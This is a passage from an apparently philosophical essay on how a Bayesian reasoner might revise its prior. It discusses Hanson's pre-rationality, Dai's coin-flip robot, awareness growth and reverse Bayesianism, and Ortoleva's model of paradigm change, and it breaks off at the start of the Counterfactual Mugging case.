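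That reply is hard to accept for a reasoner that knows it will keep switching. It can foresee the wasted work and, unlike the colleagues, could avoid it by settling on either prior. The waste is a reason to stick with one prior, but it applies much less to someone who changes their prior once and then keeps the new one.

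## Doubting a prior because of where it came from

Learning where a prior came from may give a person good reason to change it once and keep the new one. Hanson imagines someone who strongly believes that fleas sing, then learns that the belief came from an experiment that physically altered people's brains to give them odd beliefs. Keeping the belief seems irrational at that point. But the experiment provides no evidence about fleas, so it isn't obvious how a Bayesian should respond.

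The standard model doesn't help an agent that doubts its prior because of where that prior came from, since every agent in the model is certain of everyone's prior. Such an agent can assign a probability to "someone performed an experiment on me", but not to "I would have had a different prior without the experiment".

In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman points out that this certainty about priors comes from defining one prior for the whole model. The usual argument for a shared prior is that rational people with the same evidence should have the same beliefs, but that doesn't imply that they know which prior they share. In Lederman's models, the prior can vary from state to state. Hanson instead keeps the standard model and builds a larger one around it.

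### Pre-priors

Each state of Hanson's larger model, which he calls a pre-state, is a pair (ω, p), where ω is an ordinary state and p = (p₁, …, p_N) lists each agent's prior. If the coin-watcher could have started with a prior of either 0.1 or 0.5 for the two-headed coin, its nine states become eighteen pre-states.

Hanson then imagines a pre-agent for each agent, at a time before it knows which priors anyone will get. The pre-agent's probabilities over the pre-states are its pre-prior, q. They include beliefs about whatever produces priors, such as genes, upbringing or a programmer. Different agents can have different pre-priors, but Hanson requires each agent i to satisfy a pre-rationality condition:

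q_i(E | p) = p_i(E).

If the pre-agent learned which prior each agent had received, its probability for any ordinary event E should equal agent i's prior probability for E. A pre-rational agent's prior is therefore the one it would have reached by updating its pre-prior on the assignment of priors. The condition applies to every possible assignment, including those that never happened.

One objection is that nobody was ever a pre-agent. Economists have had a similar dispute about ordinary priors. Faruk Gul argues in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* that the prior stage is meaningless on one interpretation of the standard model. Bonanno and Nehring (1996) address the same worry in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*. Cowen and Hanson (2004) reply in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that a prior can describe what someone would believe if they were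 sufficiently ignorant. They add that other things people use to explain opinions, such as epistemic principles, are counterfactual too.

Another difficulty is that people learn about genes and upbringing during their lives, so a pre-agent would know nothing about them. Hanson handles this by conditioning both sides on background information B:

q_i(E | p, B) = p_i(E | B).

### Exchanged priors

Suppose one person has prior P and another has P′. The first person's pre-prior must satisfy the condition both for this assignment and for the one in which nature exchanged the two priors:

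q₁(E | p₁ = P, p₂ = P′) = P(E)

q₁(E | p₁ = P′, p₂ = P) = P′(E).

If the first person thinks E is equally likely under both assignments, the left-hand sides are equal, so P(E) = P′(E). If they think this about every event, the two priors are identical. The derivation uses only the first person's beliefs, so it doesn't require the other person to be rational or to have the same pre-prior.

Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is open, and so infinite, or closed and finite. Suppose the first gives an open universe a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.3. Suppose also that each astronomer's pre-prior makes the actual assignment of priors and the assignment with the two priors swapped equally likely overall. Bayes' rule then determines how likely each astronomer must think the actual assignment was if the universe is open,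 and how likely if it is closed.

| | Probability of the actual assignment if the universe is open | If it is closed |
|---|---|---|
| First astronomer's pre-prior | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Second astronomer's pre-prior | 0.27 | 0.78 |

The first astronomer must believe that nature was more likely to give him the prior favouring an open universe if the universe really is open. The second must believe that nature was less likely to give the first astronomer that prior if the universe is open. Each must also think that, once he knows his own prior, learning the other's gives him no further information about the universe. So they can keep their different priors only if they disagree about where those priors came from. Ordinary genetics supports neither astronomer, since the size of the universe doesn't affect which genes a child inherits.

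Hanson's other example is a gene for optimism. Suppose your mother carries such a gene, your father carries one for pessimism, and you were equally likely to inherit either. With the optimism gene, your prior that a new business will succeed is 0.8, and with the pessimism gene it is 0.4. To be pre-rational, you would have to think that your chance of getting the optimism gene was 2/3 if the business will succeed and 1/4 if it will fail. Mendel's rules make it 1/2 in both cases. If you accept those rules, you can't be pre-rational and also let your prior for the business depend on which gene you got.

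The condition doesn't determine what your prior should be instead. A prior of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 would satisfy it, as long as you would have had the same prior with the other gene. Hanson says only that a prior based on the average genetic attitudes of the species may be acceptable, and that such a prior wouldn't justify differences between people.

### Whether everyone should have the same prior

Hanson's larger aim is to show that rational people should have a common prior. This would matter because Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people with a common prior can't agree to disagree. If they have common knowledge of the probabilities they each give to an event, those probabilities must be equal. Lederman shows that the proof needs further assumptions, including common knowledge of which prior they share.

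People can satisfy Hanson's condition and still have different priors if each believes their own prior had a special origin. Many people seem inclined to believe something like this. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. They describe John and Mary, who each believe, without evidence, that they are the better reasoner. John even accepts that if he had been Mary, he would have thought Mary reasoned better. Cowen and Hanson object that how well John reasons should depend on things like his education and experience, and that once we know enough of these, it should make no difference which of the two people he is.

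This is a convincing objection to John, but it doesn't follow from pre-rationality. Hanson's argument for common priors needs the further premise that nature treated people symmetrically. That premise is plausible for genes that siblings inherit at random, but much less plausible for two reasoners built by different programmers, one carefully and one carelessly.

### A robot whose prior came from a coin flip

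Wei Dai has a counterexample, which Abram Demski retells in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*. A programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will give heads a probability of 2/3 or 1/3 when other coins are tossed. Suppose the robot gets 2/3 and later learns how the programmer chose it. If the programmer's coin was fair, a pre-rational robot would need these probabilities:

| | The next toss lands heads | The next toss lands tails |
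|---|---|---|
| The robot gets 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| The robot gets 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The robot would have to believe that the programmer's flip had a 2/3 chance of picking the right prior. But it knows that the programmer's coin has no influence on other coins. It gives heads a probability of 2/3 however the programmer's flip landed, and thinks a robot that gave heads 1/3 would have been wrong.

The robot isn't pre-rational, but it doesn't violate the laws of probability by keeping its prior of 2/3. It can conditionalize on all its evidence, and it expects its own credences to be more accurate than any others. It can't become pre-rational by updating its pre-prior on the fact that it got 2/3, because that gives 2/3 again, and it violates the pre-rationality condition only in the case where it got a different prior.

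Demski takes Dai to object that pre-rationality requires an agent to believe that a rational process created it. Hanson denies that it does in the discussion of Dai's *Reflections on Prerationality*. He says the point is to consider the information in how you were created, whether or not your creator was rational. On Demski's reading, Hanson wants people to adjust their optimism once they know it came from a random gene, and only then to trust what remains of their prior.

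Dai also complains that Hanson defines pre-rationality without explaining how an agent that lacks it could become pre-rational. He compares this with expected utility theory, which doesn't say what to do if you find you have no prior or utility function. He finds the omission troubling, though perhaps not fatal. Hanson replies that an algorithm for becoming fully rational from any starting point is too much to ask for all at once, and that researchers should slowly collect constraints on rationality.

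This answers a demand for a general procedure, but Dai's robot is a particular agent that already meets the usual constraints. Demski thinks it is fair to ask what could motivate that robot to change, or at least what it should change to. He compares Hanson's paper with John Nash's first proposal of an equilibrium in games, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Nash could propose the idea without explaining how players would reach an equilibrium. But the later finding that players often have difficulty reaching one suggests that the idea's assumptions are too strong. A lasting failure to explain how agents become pre-rational would count against Hanson's condition in the same way.

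Dai suggests a possible route for agents like this. The robot that got 2/3 and the robot that might have got 1/3 are mirror images, so each can infer that if it moved to 1/2, the other would have done the same. No other probability has this symmetry. Judged by the first robot's probability of 2/3, moving to 1/2 would raise its own expected squared error by (1/6)², or 1/36, and lower its counterpart's by (1/3)² − (1/6)², or 3/36. If the robot gives the two cases equal weight, it should favour the joint move.

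But the counterpart never existed, so a robot that cares only about its accuracy in the actual world loses the 1/36 and gains nothing. This route works only for a robot that still gives weight to a possibility it has ruled out. Dai himself is unsure whether an agent that reasons this way needs to change its prior at all, since it might coordinate its actions with its counterpart's and leave its preferences as they were.

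### Repair, correction and replacement

Demski agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the robot's position, but he doubts that pre-priors can explain what, because the robot has no pre-prior and so no obvious reason to care about a constraint on one. He would prefer a condition on the agent's own prior that would lead the agent to become pre-rational when it learned the relevant facts about its origin.

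In his example of how this might work, cosmic rays occasionally alter a robot's probabilities, as if the environment were writing a new prior into it. The robot's designers can't prevent this entirely, but they can write its probability distribution so that the robot repairs itself when it sees evidence of the alteration, unless the damage is too great. "A cosmic ray hit you in this memory cell" then serves as Hanson's background information B.

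Suppose the coin-watcher stores its prior of 0.1 in a memory cell, and a ray changes the number to 0.5. An error log records the hit, and the coin-watcher restores 0.1 from a backup. If its prior is whatever number is in the cell, its prior has changed twice. If its prior includes how it was designed to respond to evidence of damage, the prior never changed and the cell held a faulty copy. The second description is better because anyone could have confirmed it by reading the design before the ray struck, so it doesn't depend on inventing a larger prior afterwards.

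In a repair, a reasoner restores the prior it had before something unrelated to the truth altered it. The ray's change was a replacement, since it gave the coin-watcher a new number for no reason the coin-watcher accepted. In a correction, a reasoner finds a fault in its present prior by standards it still accepts, and moves to a prior it never had. Dai's robot and the person with the optimism gene would need a correction because neither has an earlier prior to restore.

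Cowen and Hanson argue that repair and correction aren't so different. If John found out that a memory error had abruptly changed one of his long-standing beliefs, he would presumably want the old belief back. They ask why he should be more accepting of the random processes that produced his earliest beliefs. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson similarly argues that someone who learned that a probe had randomly changed their prior a few minutes ago would probably want to reverse the change.

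The comparison gives John a good reason to doubt his earliest beliefs, but he can't work out from it what to believe instead. After the memory error, he can go back to an old belief that he has reasons to trust, but if he finds out that a random gene made him optimistic, he has no earlier belief to go back to.

The fact that the old prior came first isn't enough reason to restore it, even as a repair. Suppose an agent's dogmatic prior makes it expect disaster if it ever departs from some poor policy, and a ray happens to replace that prior with a reasonable one. By the agent's old standards it should reverse the change, but by its new ones that would be a serious mistake. We usually side with the earlier prior because a random change to a prior that works will probably make it worse. That is a judgment about reliability, so it can favour the new prior in unusual cases.

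A commenter on *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* contrasts Hanson's view with that of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds that you don't have to give up a prior just because a biased process created it. Every justification eventually rests on something that has no further justification, so no one could meet a demand for an unbiased origin at every step. This is a sound objection to doubting everything at once, since that would leave no standards for making a correction. It is less help to the optimist, who can doubt one feature of their prior while relying on the rest, including their belief in Mendel's rules.

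Learning where a prior came from can also give you ordinary evidence. Suppose you learn that you have a gene for optimism and have never checked your forecasts. You might reasonably lower them, just as you would if you had found them consistently too high. If you had already checked and adjusted them, you would learn nothing new about them from the gene. A prior's origin matters most where there is no track record. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* describes an AI whose drunk programmer set its "optimism" parameter by hitting keys at random. The AI learns to predict the world accurately, but the parameter still skews its views about anything it doesn't know.

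### Averaging beliefs and averaging values

Demski thinks it seems reasonable for two people to do something like average their beliefs if they discover that those beliefs differ only because of genetic chance. A commenter on his essay tests this idea with an extreme case in which everyone, at birth, rolls a six-sided die for each proposition and takes a tenth of the result as their prior for it. A person who rolls a 6 starts at 0.6, while the average prior is 0.35. The commenter sees no reason for that person to replace 0.6 with 0.35, since both numbers are arbitrary.

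If we measure inaccuracy by squared error, there is a reason to replace a prior set by the die with the average of the possible priors, 0.35. For a true proposition, the priors from the die have an average error of about 0.45, while a prior of 0.35 has an error of about 0.42. For a false one, the figures are about 0.15 and 0.12. The difference in both cases is the variance of the priors, about 0.03, so the reasoner can expect averaging to reduce the error without knowing whether the proposition is true.

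But a person who rolled a 6 and trusts the result expects averaging to make them less accurate. By their own prior of 0.6, moving to 0.35 raises their expected squared error by 0.25², or about 0.06. They will see the benefit of averaging only if they judge the change without using the prior in question. Hanson's pre-agent is a formal way to do this, which is the main appeal of the idea despite the difficulties with pre-priors.

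The argument for averaging depends on the measure of error, and Yudkowsky rejects it partly because some measures don't reward averaging. Averaging also leaves any shared bias in place. If Dai's programmer had chosen between 0.9 and 0.7 for a fair coin, the average would be 0.8, still far too high. A participant in the same discussion concludes that averaging is better than doing nothing but worse than a proper Bayesian update.

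Like priors, values come from genes and upbringing. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists have accepted personal utilities but not truly personal probabilities, when Savage's theory derives both separately for each decision maker. Dai uses this parallel to object to Hanson. If we should reason like pre-agents who learn which priors they got, perhaps we should also act like pre-agents who learn which utility functions they got. A utility function doesn't change in response to information, so every version of a person that might have existed would need the same one. Dai thinks this is absurd enough to count against pre-rationality, unless there is some reason to exempt values.

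Hanson thinks your beliefs shouldn't change when you change and the world doesn't, because beliefs are about the world. Your values are about you, so they can reasonably change when you do. Suppose you love tea and dislike coffee, your sister has the opposite tastes, and you learn that a random gene made the difference. If you both averaged your utilities, you would each become indifferent between the drinks and lose your reason to choose the one you enjoy. The argument from squared error doesn't apply, because there is no correct utility for tea that averaging could bring you closer to.

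Dai replies that people's beliefs, too, can change when nothing but the people themselves has changed, and that expected utility theory also treats a change of values over time as irrational, because decisions made at different times then conflict. Hanson answers that such conflicts are unfortunate but not irrational, since two people can have different preferences at the same time without either being irrational. Dai still thinks that preference has objective and subjective parts, but suspects that the prior and the utility function may not be the right way to divide them.

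He may be right about some cases. Cowen and Hanson say that the theory of disagreement can apply to morality if people believe that moral questions have objectively correct answers. If someone who believes this learns that a random gene produced one of their moral convictions, they have the same reason to average it with other people's convictions as the optimist has to average a forecast with other people's forecasts. Conversely, if a prior measures only how much an agent cares about each possible world, the robots with priors of 2/3 and 1/3 differ as tea and coffee drinkers do, and neither has made a mistake that averaging could reduce.

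## Revising a prior when a new possibility comes to mind

Dai's robot and the person with a gene for optimism doubt probabilities they already have, but someone who thinks of a new possibility has not yet given it a probability. Suppose a doctor is wondering why a patient coughs. She gives a probability of 0.5 to a cold, 0.3 to an allergy and 0.2 to asthma, and treats these as the only explanations. Then it occurs to her that a drug the patient takes might be the cause.

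Philosophers call this awareness growth, which means coming to consider a possibility that earlier probabilities did not cover. The doctor can't work out what to believe next by conditionalizing. She has observed nothing new about the patient, and to calculate P(A | E) she would need an old probability for the drug, which she doesn't have. Her three old probabilities also add up to 1, so if she only conditionalized, she would have to stay certain that the cause was a cold, an allergy or asthma.

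Modelling the doctor as having given the drug a probability of zero would misdescribe her state of mind. Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that someone who gives an event zero probability would bet everything against it. The doctor couldn't have considered such a bet, because a person who is unaware of an event is also unaware of its negation.

Awareness can grow by refinement or by expansion. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, illustrates both with the philosopher Richard Bradley's example of tomorrow's weather. Someone considering whether it will be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny may realize that it could also be either humid or not humid. This is a refinement, because it divides the old possibilities more finely. If the person instead realizes that it might be misty, and mist excludes the other four, this is an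 expansion.

### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known rule for awareness growth comes from the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, require the reasoner to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities. If P is the old assignment and P′ the new one, then for any two old possibilities A and B,

P′(A) / P′(B) = P(A) / P(B).

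If the doctor gives the drug a probability of 0.2, the old explanations must share the remaining 0.8 in their old proportions.

| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Allergy | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Asthma | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Drug | none | 0.2 |

If she later rules out the drug and conditionalizes, she returns to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so reverse Bayesianism is conditionalization run backward. The rule doesn't determine the drug's probability. She gave it 0.2, but she could have given it 0.01 or 0.9 and still obeyed the rule. In a refinement, the old probabilities don't change. If the chance of cold, cloudy weather was 0.2, the humid and dry versions divide that 0.2 between them.

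Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. The main new assumption is that a person's ranking of lotteries, gambles with known odds, doesn't depend on which other options the person is considering. In their theory, a person's attitudes to risk therefore stay the same after the discovery, as do the relative likelihoods of the original events. Schipper and a colleague tested the assumption about risk in an experiment and couldn't reject it, though their subjects learned only of extra outcomes in some lotteries. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later generalized the theory so that a discovery can also rule out some of the old states.

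The rule is plausible for the doctor, because thinking of the drug gives her no reason to reconsider whether a cold is more likely than an allergy. But some new possibilities are more relevant to one old possibility than to another.

### The singer and the coin

In Mahtani's example, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower and give a probability of 0.5 to the singer being the landlord and 0.5 to it being Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, you also give 0.5 to "the singer is a tenant". Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.

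"Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" had equal probabilities, so reverse Bayesianism requires them to stay equal when you realize there may be another tenant. This forces you to give zero probability to the other tenant singing. A sensible person would probably raise the probability that a tenant is singing, because there may be two tenants and there is only one landlord.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson had already restricted the rule for other reasons. In their version, the probabilities of two old propositions must keep their ratio only if the new possibility is irrelevant to comparing them. It is irrelevant if it excludes both propositions, or if supposing it true leaves their ratio unchanged. If the other tenant is singing, then neither Bob nor the landlord is, so those two must stay equally probable, but the probability that a tenant is singing can rise. You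 could, for instance, give each of the three people a probability of 1/3.

Mahtani's second example has the same structure but needs a different answer. You are about to see a toss of a fair ten-pence coin, and you think that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Stonehenge excludes both heads and the lion, so the restricted rule requires the probabilities of heads and the lion to stay equal. If Stonehenge gets 0.1, heads must fall to 0.45, although you still know that the coin is fair. Clearly heads should stay at 0.5 and only the lion's probability should fall, to 0.4.

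| | Landlord, or heads | Bob, or the lion | Other tenant, or Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, in both cases | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Singer, a sensible revision | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Coin, a sensible revision | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Mahtani concludes that no plausible restriction of the rule gives the right results. This seems right for any restriction based only on the old probabilities and the logical relations between the propositions, because these are the same in both cases. The cases differ in what you know about coins and households. Mahtani therefore thinks a theory must include a person's dispositions toward propositions they have not yet thought of. Before you heard of the Stonehenge design, you were already disposed to think that a picture on one side of a coin wouldn't affect how it lands.

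Others have tried to keep more of the standard picture. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides awareness growth into two stages. The reasoner first works out how the new set of possibilities relates to the old one, and only then extends its beliefs. He argues that Mahtani's cases concern the first stage. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesianism needs no amendment, because whenever a person's awareness grows, they are becoming better able to tell possibilities apart. On this view, even the doctor's new idea is a refinement, because it divides something she had already left room for but couldn't have described.

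### Whether the arguments for conditionalization carry over

Examples alone do not supply a rule for awareness growth, but the standard arguments for conditionalization might if they also applied to it. In *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, Pettigrew (2022) tries six of these arguments and gets three different answers.

Arguments from expected value, such as Greaves and Wallace's, don't constrain how someone should revise her prior when a new possibility comes to mind. They are ways of evaluating plans, but nobody can deliberately plan for a particular new idea without already having it. Pettigrew thinks one could treat the plan as a disposition instead. A more serious problem is that the states in the doctor's old prior don't specify which ideas will occur to her, so she can't use that prior to calculate how well any plan would do.

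The Dutch book argument does better, since it still requires her prior to be a weighted average of the credences she might end up with. But this requirement rules out almost nothing. Suppose that thinking of the drug makes her double the probability of an allergy, from 0.3 to 0.6, for no good reason. Her plan still meets the requirement if some other idea would have lowered the probability to 0.1, because 0.3 is a weighted average of 0.6 and 0.1 (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3).

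The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that the reasoner should adopt whichever credences its prior now expects to be best. In a refinement, this means keeping every old credence, which Pettigrew considers too strict. Pettigrew imagines someone who gives 1/3 each to a friend being liberal, centrist or conservative, and then discovers that there are two kinds of liberal. With no information about how common any of these views is, the person might reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four. This example is less convincing than Mahtani's because the answer depends on how one lists the options. Someone who then discovered two kinds of conservative would have to change every credence again. In an expansion, Gallow's argument does not determine the new credences, because the old possibilities no longer cover everything that might be true.

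Pettigrew concludes more generally from these results that a prior has authority over a person only while that person "inhabits" it, or sees the world through it. Illness, grief or a new idea can make someone step outside their credences and reconsider them. Usually only some credences are affected, so the doctor may rethink hers about the cough while remaining just as sure of her friends' birthdays. He argues that new ideas do this more often than new evidence because people have usually considered the evidence as a possibility before it arrives.

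The doctor also has a specific reason to give up her old probabilities. They would lead her to buy a set of bets that could lose money but never make any. She would pay 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 if the cause is a cold, 0.3 for one on an allergy and 0.2 for one on asthma. The tickets cost 1 in total, which she gets back if any of the three is the cause and loses if the cause is the drug. She could not have seen this fault before she thought of the drug.

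On Pettigrew's account, however, a person needs no such reason. He says there are norms for what to do while a prior keeps its authority but none for when it should lose it. He considers the objection that someone who moves from 0.4 to 0.6 for rain without learning anything does worse than if they had stayed at 0.5 throughout. Their squared errors at the two times add up to 0.52 whether or not it rains, compared with 0.50 for a steady 0.5. Pettigrew replies that by the later time a steady 0.5 is no longer available, and that staying at 0.4 is better than moving to 0.6 only if it stays dry. This shows that the move isn't certain to do harm, but it doesn't provide the reason for moving that Levi would ask for.

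According to Pettigrew, priors tend to lose their authority when people realize that, had they known of the possibility from the start, they would have begun with different credences and so would now hold different ones. This description would also work well as a norm. It explains why the doctor should lower her confidence that the patient has a cold but keep her credences about the birthdays the same.

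### A reserve for theories no one has thought of

A reasoner can prepare for unknown possibilities without being able to describe them. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, add a catch-all hypothesis, which is only that none of the explicit hypotheses is true. When someone proposes a new theory, the reasoner splits it off from the catch-all and keeps the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities the same.

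In their main example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and checks each with a test strip for Salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five strips are positive. The probability of this result is one in ten billion with precautions and one in 3,125 without, so the evidence favours the hypothesis that the kitchen doesn't take precautions by 3.2 million to 1. But the result is so improbable on both hypotheses that she thinks of a third, that the strips are contaminated and would always be positive.

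Suppose she decides she should have given contaminated strips a starting probability of 0.001 and divided the rest equally between the other two. Applying the five results to all three hypotheses gives contamination a probability of about 0.86. The ratio between the two old hypotheses is still 3.2 million to 1. Evidence she already had now supports a theory she hadn't thought of when she collected it. Under standard conditionalization this can't happen, because she has already used that evidence and the new theory had no probability for it to raise.

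The catch-all makes no predictions, unlike the larger priors that modellers invent to turn a revision into an update. The inspector can't calculate how probable five positive strips would be if "something else" were true, so she can't update the catch-all as she updates the other hypotheses. For this reason the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that the catch-all should have no numerical probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn represent it with sets of probability assignments rather than a single one. In their model of choice, Karni and Vierø (2016) instead give the decision maker a degree of belief that it will discover outcomes it can't yet imagine, and even a utility for those outcomes.

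John Earman worried that if the reserve does have a number, later theories can get very low probabilities simply because they came later. If the reserve starts at 0.1 and each new theory takes half of what remains, the first theory gets 0.05 and the tenth about 0.0001. He also thought that splitting theories off one at a time was a poor description of scientific revolutions. Wenmackers and Romeijn say that their version avoids both problems.

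But their version has a drawback, as *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows. An ordinary Bayesian that gives the true hypothesis some probability is guaranteed to come to agree with its predictions, but an open-minded one is not, because people can keep proposing false theories tailored to past data. After ten tosses of a fair coin, for example, someone can propose that the coin was bound to produce that sequence. The new theory gives the record a probability of 1, compared with 1/1024 for a fair coin, so even a starting probability of 0.01 rises to about 0.91. The next toss may refute it, but by then someone can propose another.

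*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* offers a repaired version that regains a form of the guarantee. It treats a new theory as having predicted past evidence exactly as well as the reasoner did, so that evidence can't favour the theory. The inspector would then need to test more dishes, with the suspect strips or preferably with new ones, before she could count any evidence in favour of contamination. That seems too cautious in her case, since contamination is a familiar kind of fault and nobody would suspect her of tailoring the theory to fit five results.

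### Replacing a prior that failed a test

The inspector began to doubt her hypotheses because they made the evidence so improbable. In *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, the economist Pietro Ortoleva (2012) turns this into a rule for reasoners who are aware of all the relevant possibilities from the start. His agent has several candidate priors, a weight for each, and a threshold. It first uses only the candidate with the greatest weight. If this prior gave the evidence a probability above the threshold, the agent conditionalizes as usual. Otherwise it updates the original weights on the evidence, adopts the candidate that now has the greatest weight, and conditionalizes that candidate on the same evidence.

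Suppose the weights are 0.9 for "fair" and 0.1 for "two-headed", and the threshold is 0.01. The agent starts with "fair". Six heads in a row have probability 1/64 under that prior, which is above the threshold, so the agent keeps it. Seven heads have probability 1/128, which is below the threshold, so the agent switches entirely to "two-headed". An ordinary Bayesian with the same weights uses both candidates throughout.

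| Heads in a row | Probability under "fair" | Ortoleva's agent: chance of another head | Bayesian: weight of "two-headed" | Bayesian: chance of another head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.0156 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 0.0078 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Ortoleva's agent changes its prior late and then changes it too much. The updated weights would already favour "two-headed" by the fourth head, but the agent doesn't consult them until the seventh, when it becomes certain of "two-headed". If the eighth toss lands tails, the whole record has a probability of 1/256 under "fair", so the agent consults its weights again. It then returns to "fair", because tails rules out "two-headed".

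The threshold is a crude test because it applies to all the evidence as a single event. Every particular sequence of seven tosses has a probability of 1/128 under "fair", including unremarkable ones. A mixed sequence does no harm here, because the agent reopens the question and chooses "fair" again. With more candidates, though, a long enough record would always reopen the question, and the agent would use whichever candidate the evidence currently favoured.

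The 2010 working paper of the same title derives this behaviour from axioms. The agent maximizes expected utility before and after any evidence, its ranking of outcomes doesn't change, and once it learns an event it ignores what would have happened otherwise. It would be an ordinary Bayesian if it also satisfied dynamic consistency, which here means that learning an event never reverses its ranking of two acts that differ only if the event occurs. Ortoleva replaces dynamic consistency with a weaker requirement that rules out circular reactions. For example, if the agent would be sure of B on learning A, sure of C on learning B, and sure of A on learning C, then its preferences after learning A and after learning C must be the same.

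Without dynamic consistency, the agent will sometimes make choices it would have planned against. Suppose that after seven heads it is offered a bet that wins 1 if the next toss lands heads and loses 9 otherwise. Before any toss, it would plan to refuse, but after seven heads it accepts. Under its original prior, the expected loss from accepting is 4/128, or about 0.03, which is small because the switch is rare. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, shows more generally that someone who almost always follows Bayes' rule is open only to small Dutch books. A Bayesian who averaged both candidates, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, would expect to gain about 0.07 from the same choice.

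Ortoleva defends using one candidate at a time mainly on the grounds that models take effort to work out. An investor might rely on a single economic model in ordinary times and look for another only after a crash that the model made very improbable. This is a good reason for a person with limited time, but not for an agent that can average its candidates without effort. Averaging isn't always best either. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) shows that some non-Bayesian updating can outperform Bayes' rule when the agent's model is wrong. *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people eventually gave up their old model for a completely different one if a change of regime was possible.

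Schipper's note of October 2025 combines Ortoleva's model with reverse Bayesianism. He asks why anyone should keep the old ratios once the set of possibilities behind them proves incomplete. In his model, a new idea alone can make an agent change priors. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.99 to a prior on which p and not-p are equally likely, and 0.01 to one on which p is twice as likely as not-p. It then becomes aware of a second question, q. The agent extends the first prior to cover q in a hundred different ways and divides the 0.99 equally among them, so each has a weight of 0.0099. It extends the second prior in only one way, with the full weight of 0.01. That extension now has the most weight, so the agent adopts it. The odds on p have gone from even to 2 to 1, although every extension preserved the old ratios.

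Schipper presents this as either a criticism or a generalization of reverse Bayesianism, but it is better evidence against choosing the single candidate with the most weight. An agent that averaged all 101 extensions would assign p the same probability as if it had averaged the two original priors. The result depends on how finely the agent divides its uncertainty about q only because the agent chooses one candidate.

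### What a reviser keeps

Each of these rules holds something constant while the prior changes.

| Rule | What stays constant | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse Bayesianism | Ratios between old possibilities; attitudes to risk | Their total probability |
| Open-minded Bayesianism | Ratios between explicit hypotheses | What the catch-all contains |
| Pettigrew's view | Credences that still have authority for the person | All the others |
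| Ortoleva's model | Utilities, weights and threshold | The prior in use |

Keeping the ratios between probabilities constant is neither necessary nor sufficient for being the same reasoner. The guest who thinks of a second tenant is still the same guest, even though the ratio of "landlord" to "tenant" has changed, and two different doctors can have the same ratios for every disease.

Ortoleva's agent is a harder case for anyone who identifies agents by their preferences over policies. After seven heads it ranks policies differently than it did at the start, so by that standard it is a new agent. If the next toss lands tails, it goes back to its first prior, and the old agent has apparently returned. Yet anyone who knew its utilities, weights and threshold could have written down before the first toss how it would choose after any sequence. It is much more natural to say that one agent used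 two priors and never changed how it chose between them.

The agent keeps a constant pattern of choices in response to evidence, and the particular weights in the model are one description of that pattern. Ortoleva shows that different sets of candidates and weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. For instance, a modeller can always add a candidate with so little weight that the agent never uses it.

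No one can write down such a pattern for ideas that no one has had yet. Mahtani's dispositions are the nearest substitute. If someone had asked you last week whether a different picture on the tails side would make heads less likely, you would have said no, and your revision today agrees with that answer. *Open-minded updatelessness* uses a related standard, on which an agent revises its prior to the one it now thinks it should have had at the outset. But what you now think your prior should have been may differ from what you would have said last week, and only what you would have said connects the new prior to your earlier outlook.

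Sometimes there may be no earlier disposition to find. Pettigrew discusses people who first encounter the hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago, complete with false memories. Such a person may stop trusting every credence they had, and their old outlook may not settle what they should believe next. If so, they are still the same person in the ordinary sense, but their old beliefs no longer explain their new ones.

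## Commitments made under an earlier prior

Someone who revises a prior may already have made plans that only the old prior justified. Often this doesn't matter much, because the plans can simply be changed. The doctor who thinks of the drug, for example, can drop the treatment she had planned for a cold. It matters more when other people have predicted what the agent would do and acted on the prediction, because an agent that drops the plan may then lose whatever it would have gained from the prediction.

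### Paying after the coin has landed

Vladimir Nesov describes the standard case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being that never lies and can predict what people would do, has tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on tails. You hear about the arrangement only now, and you will never meet Omega again.

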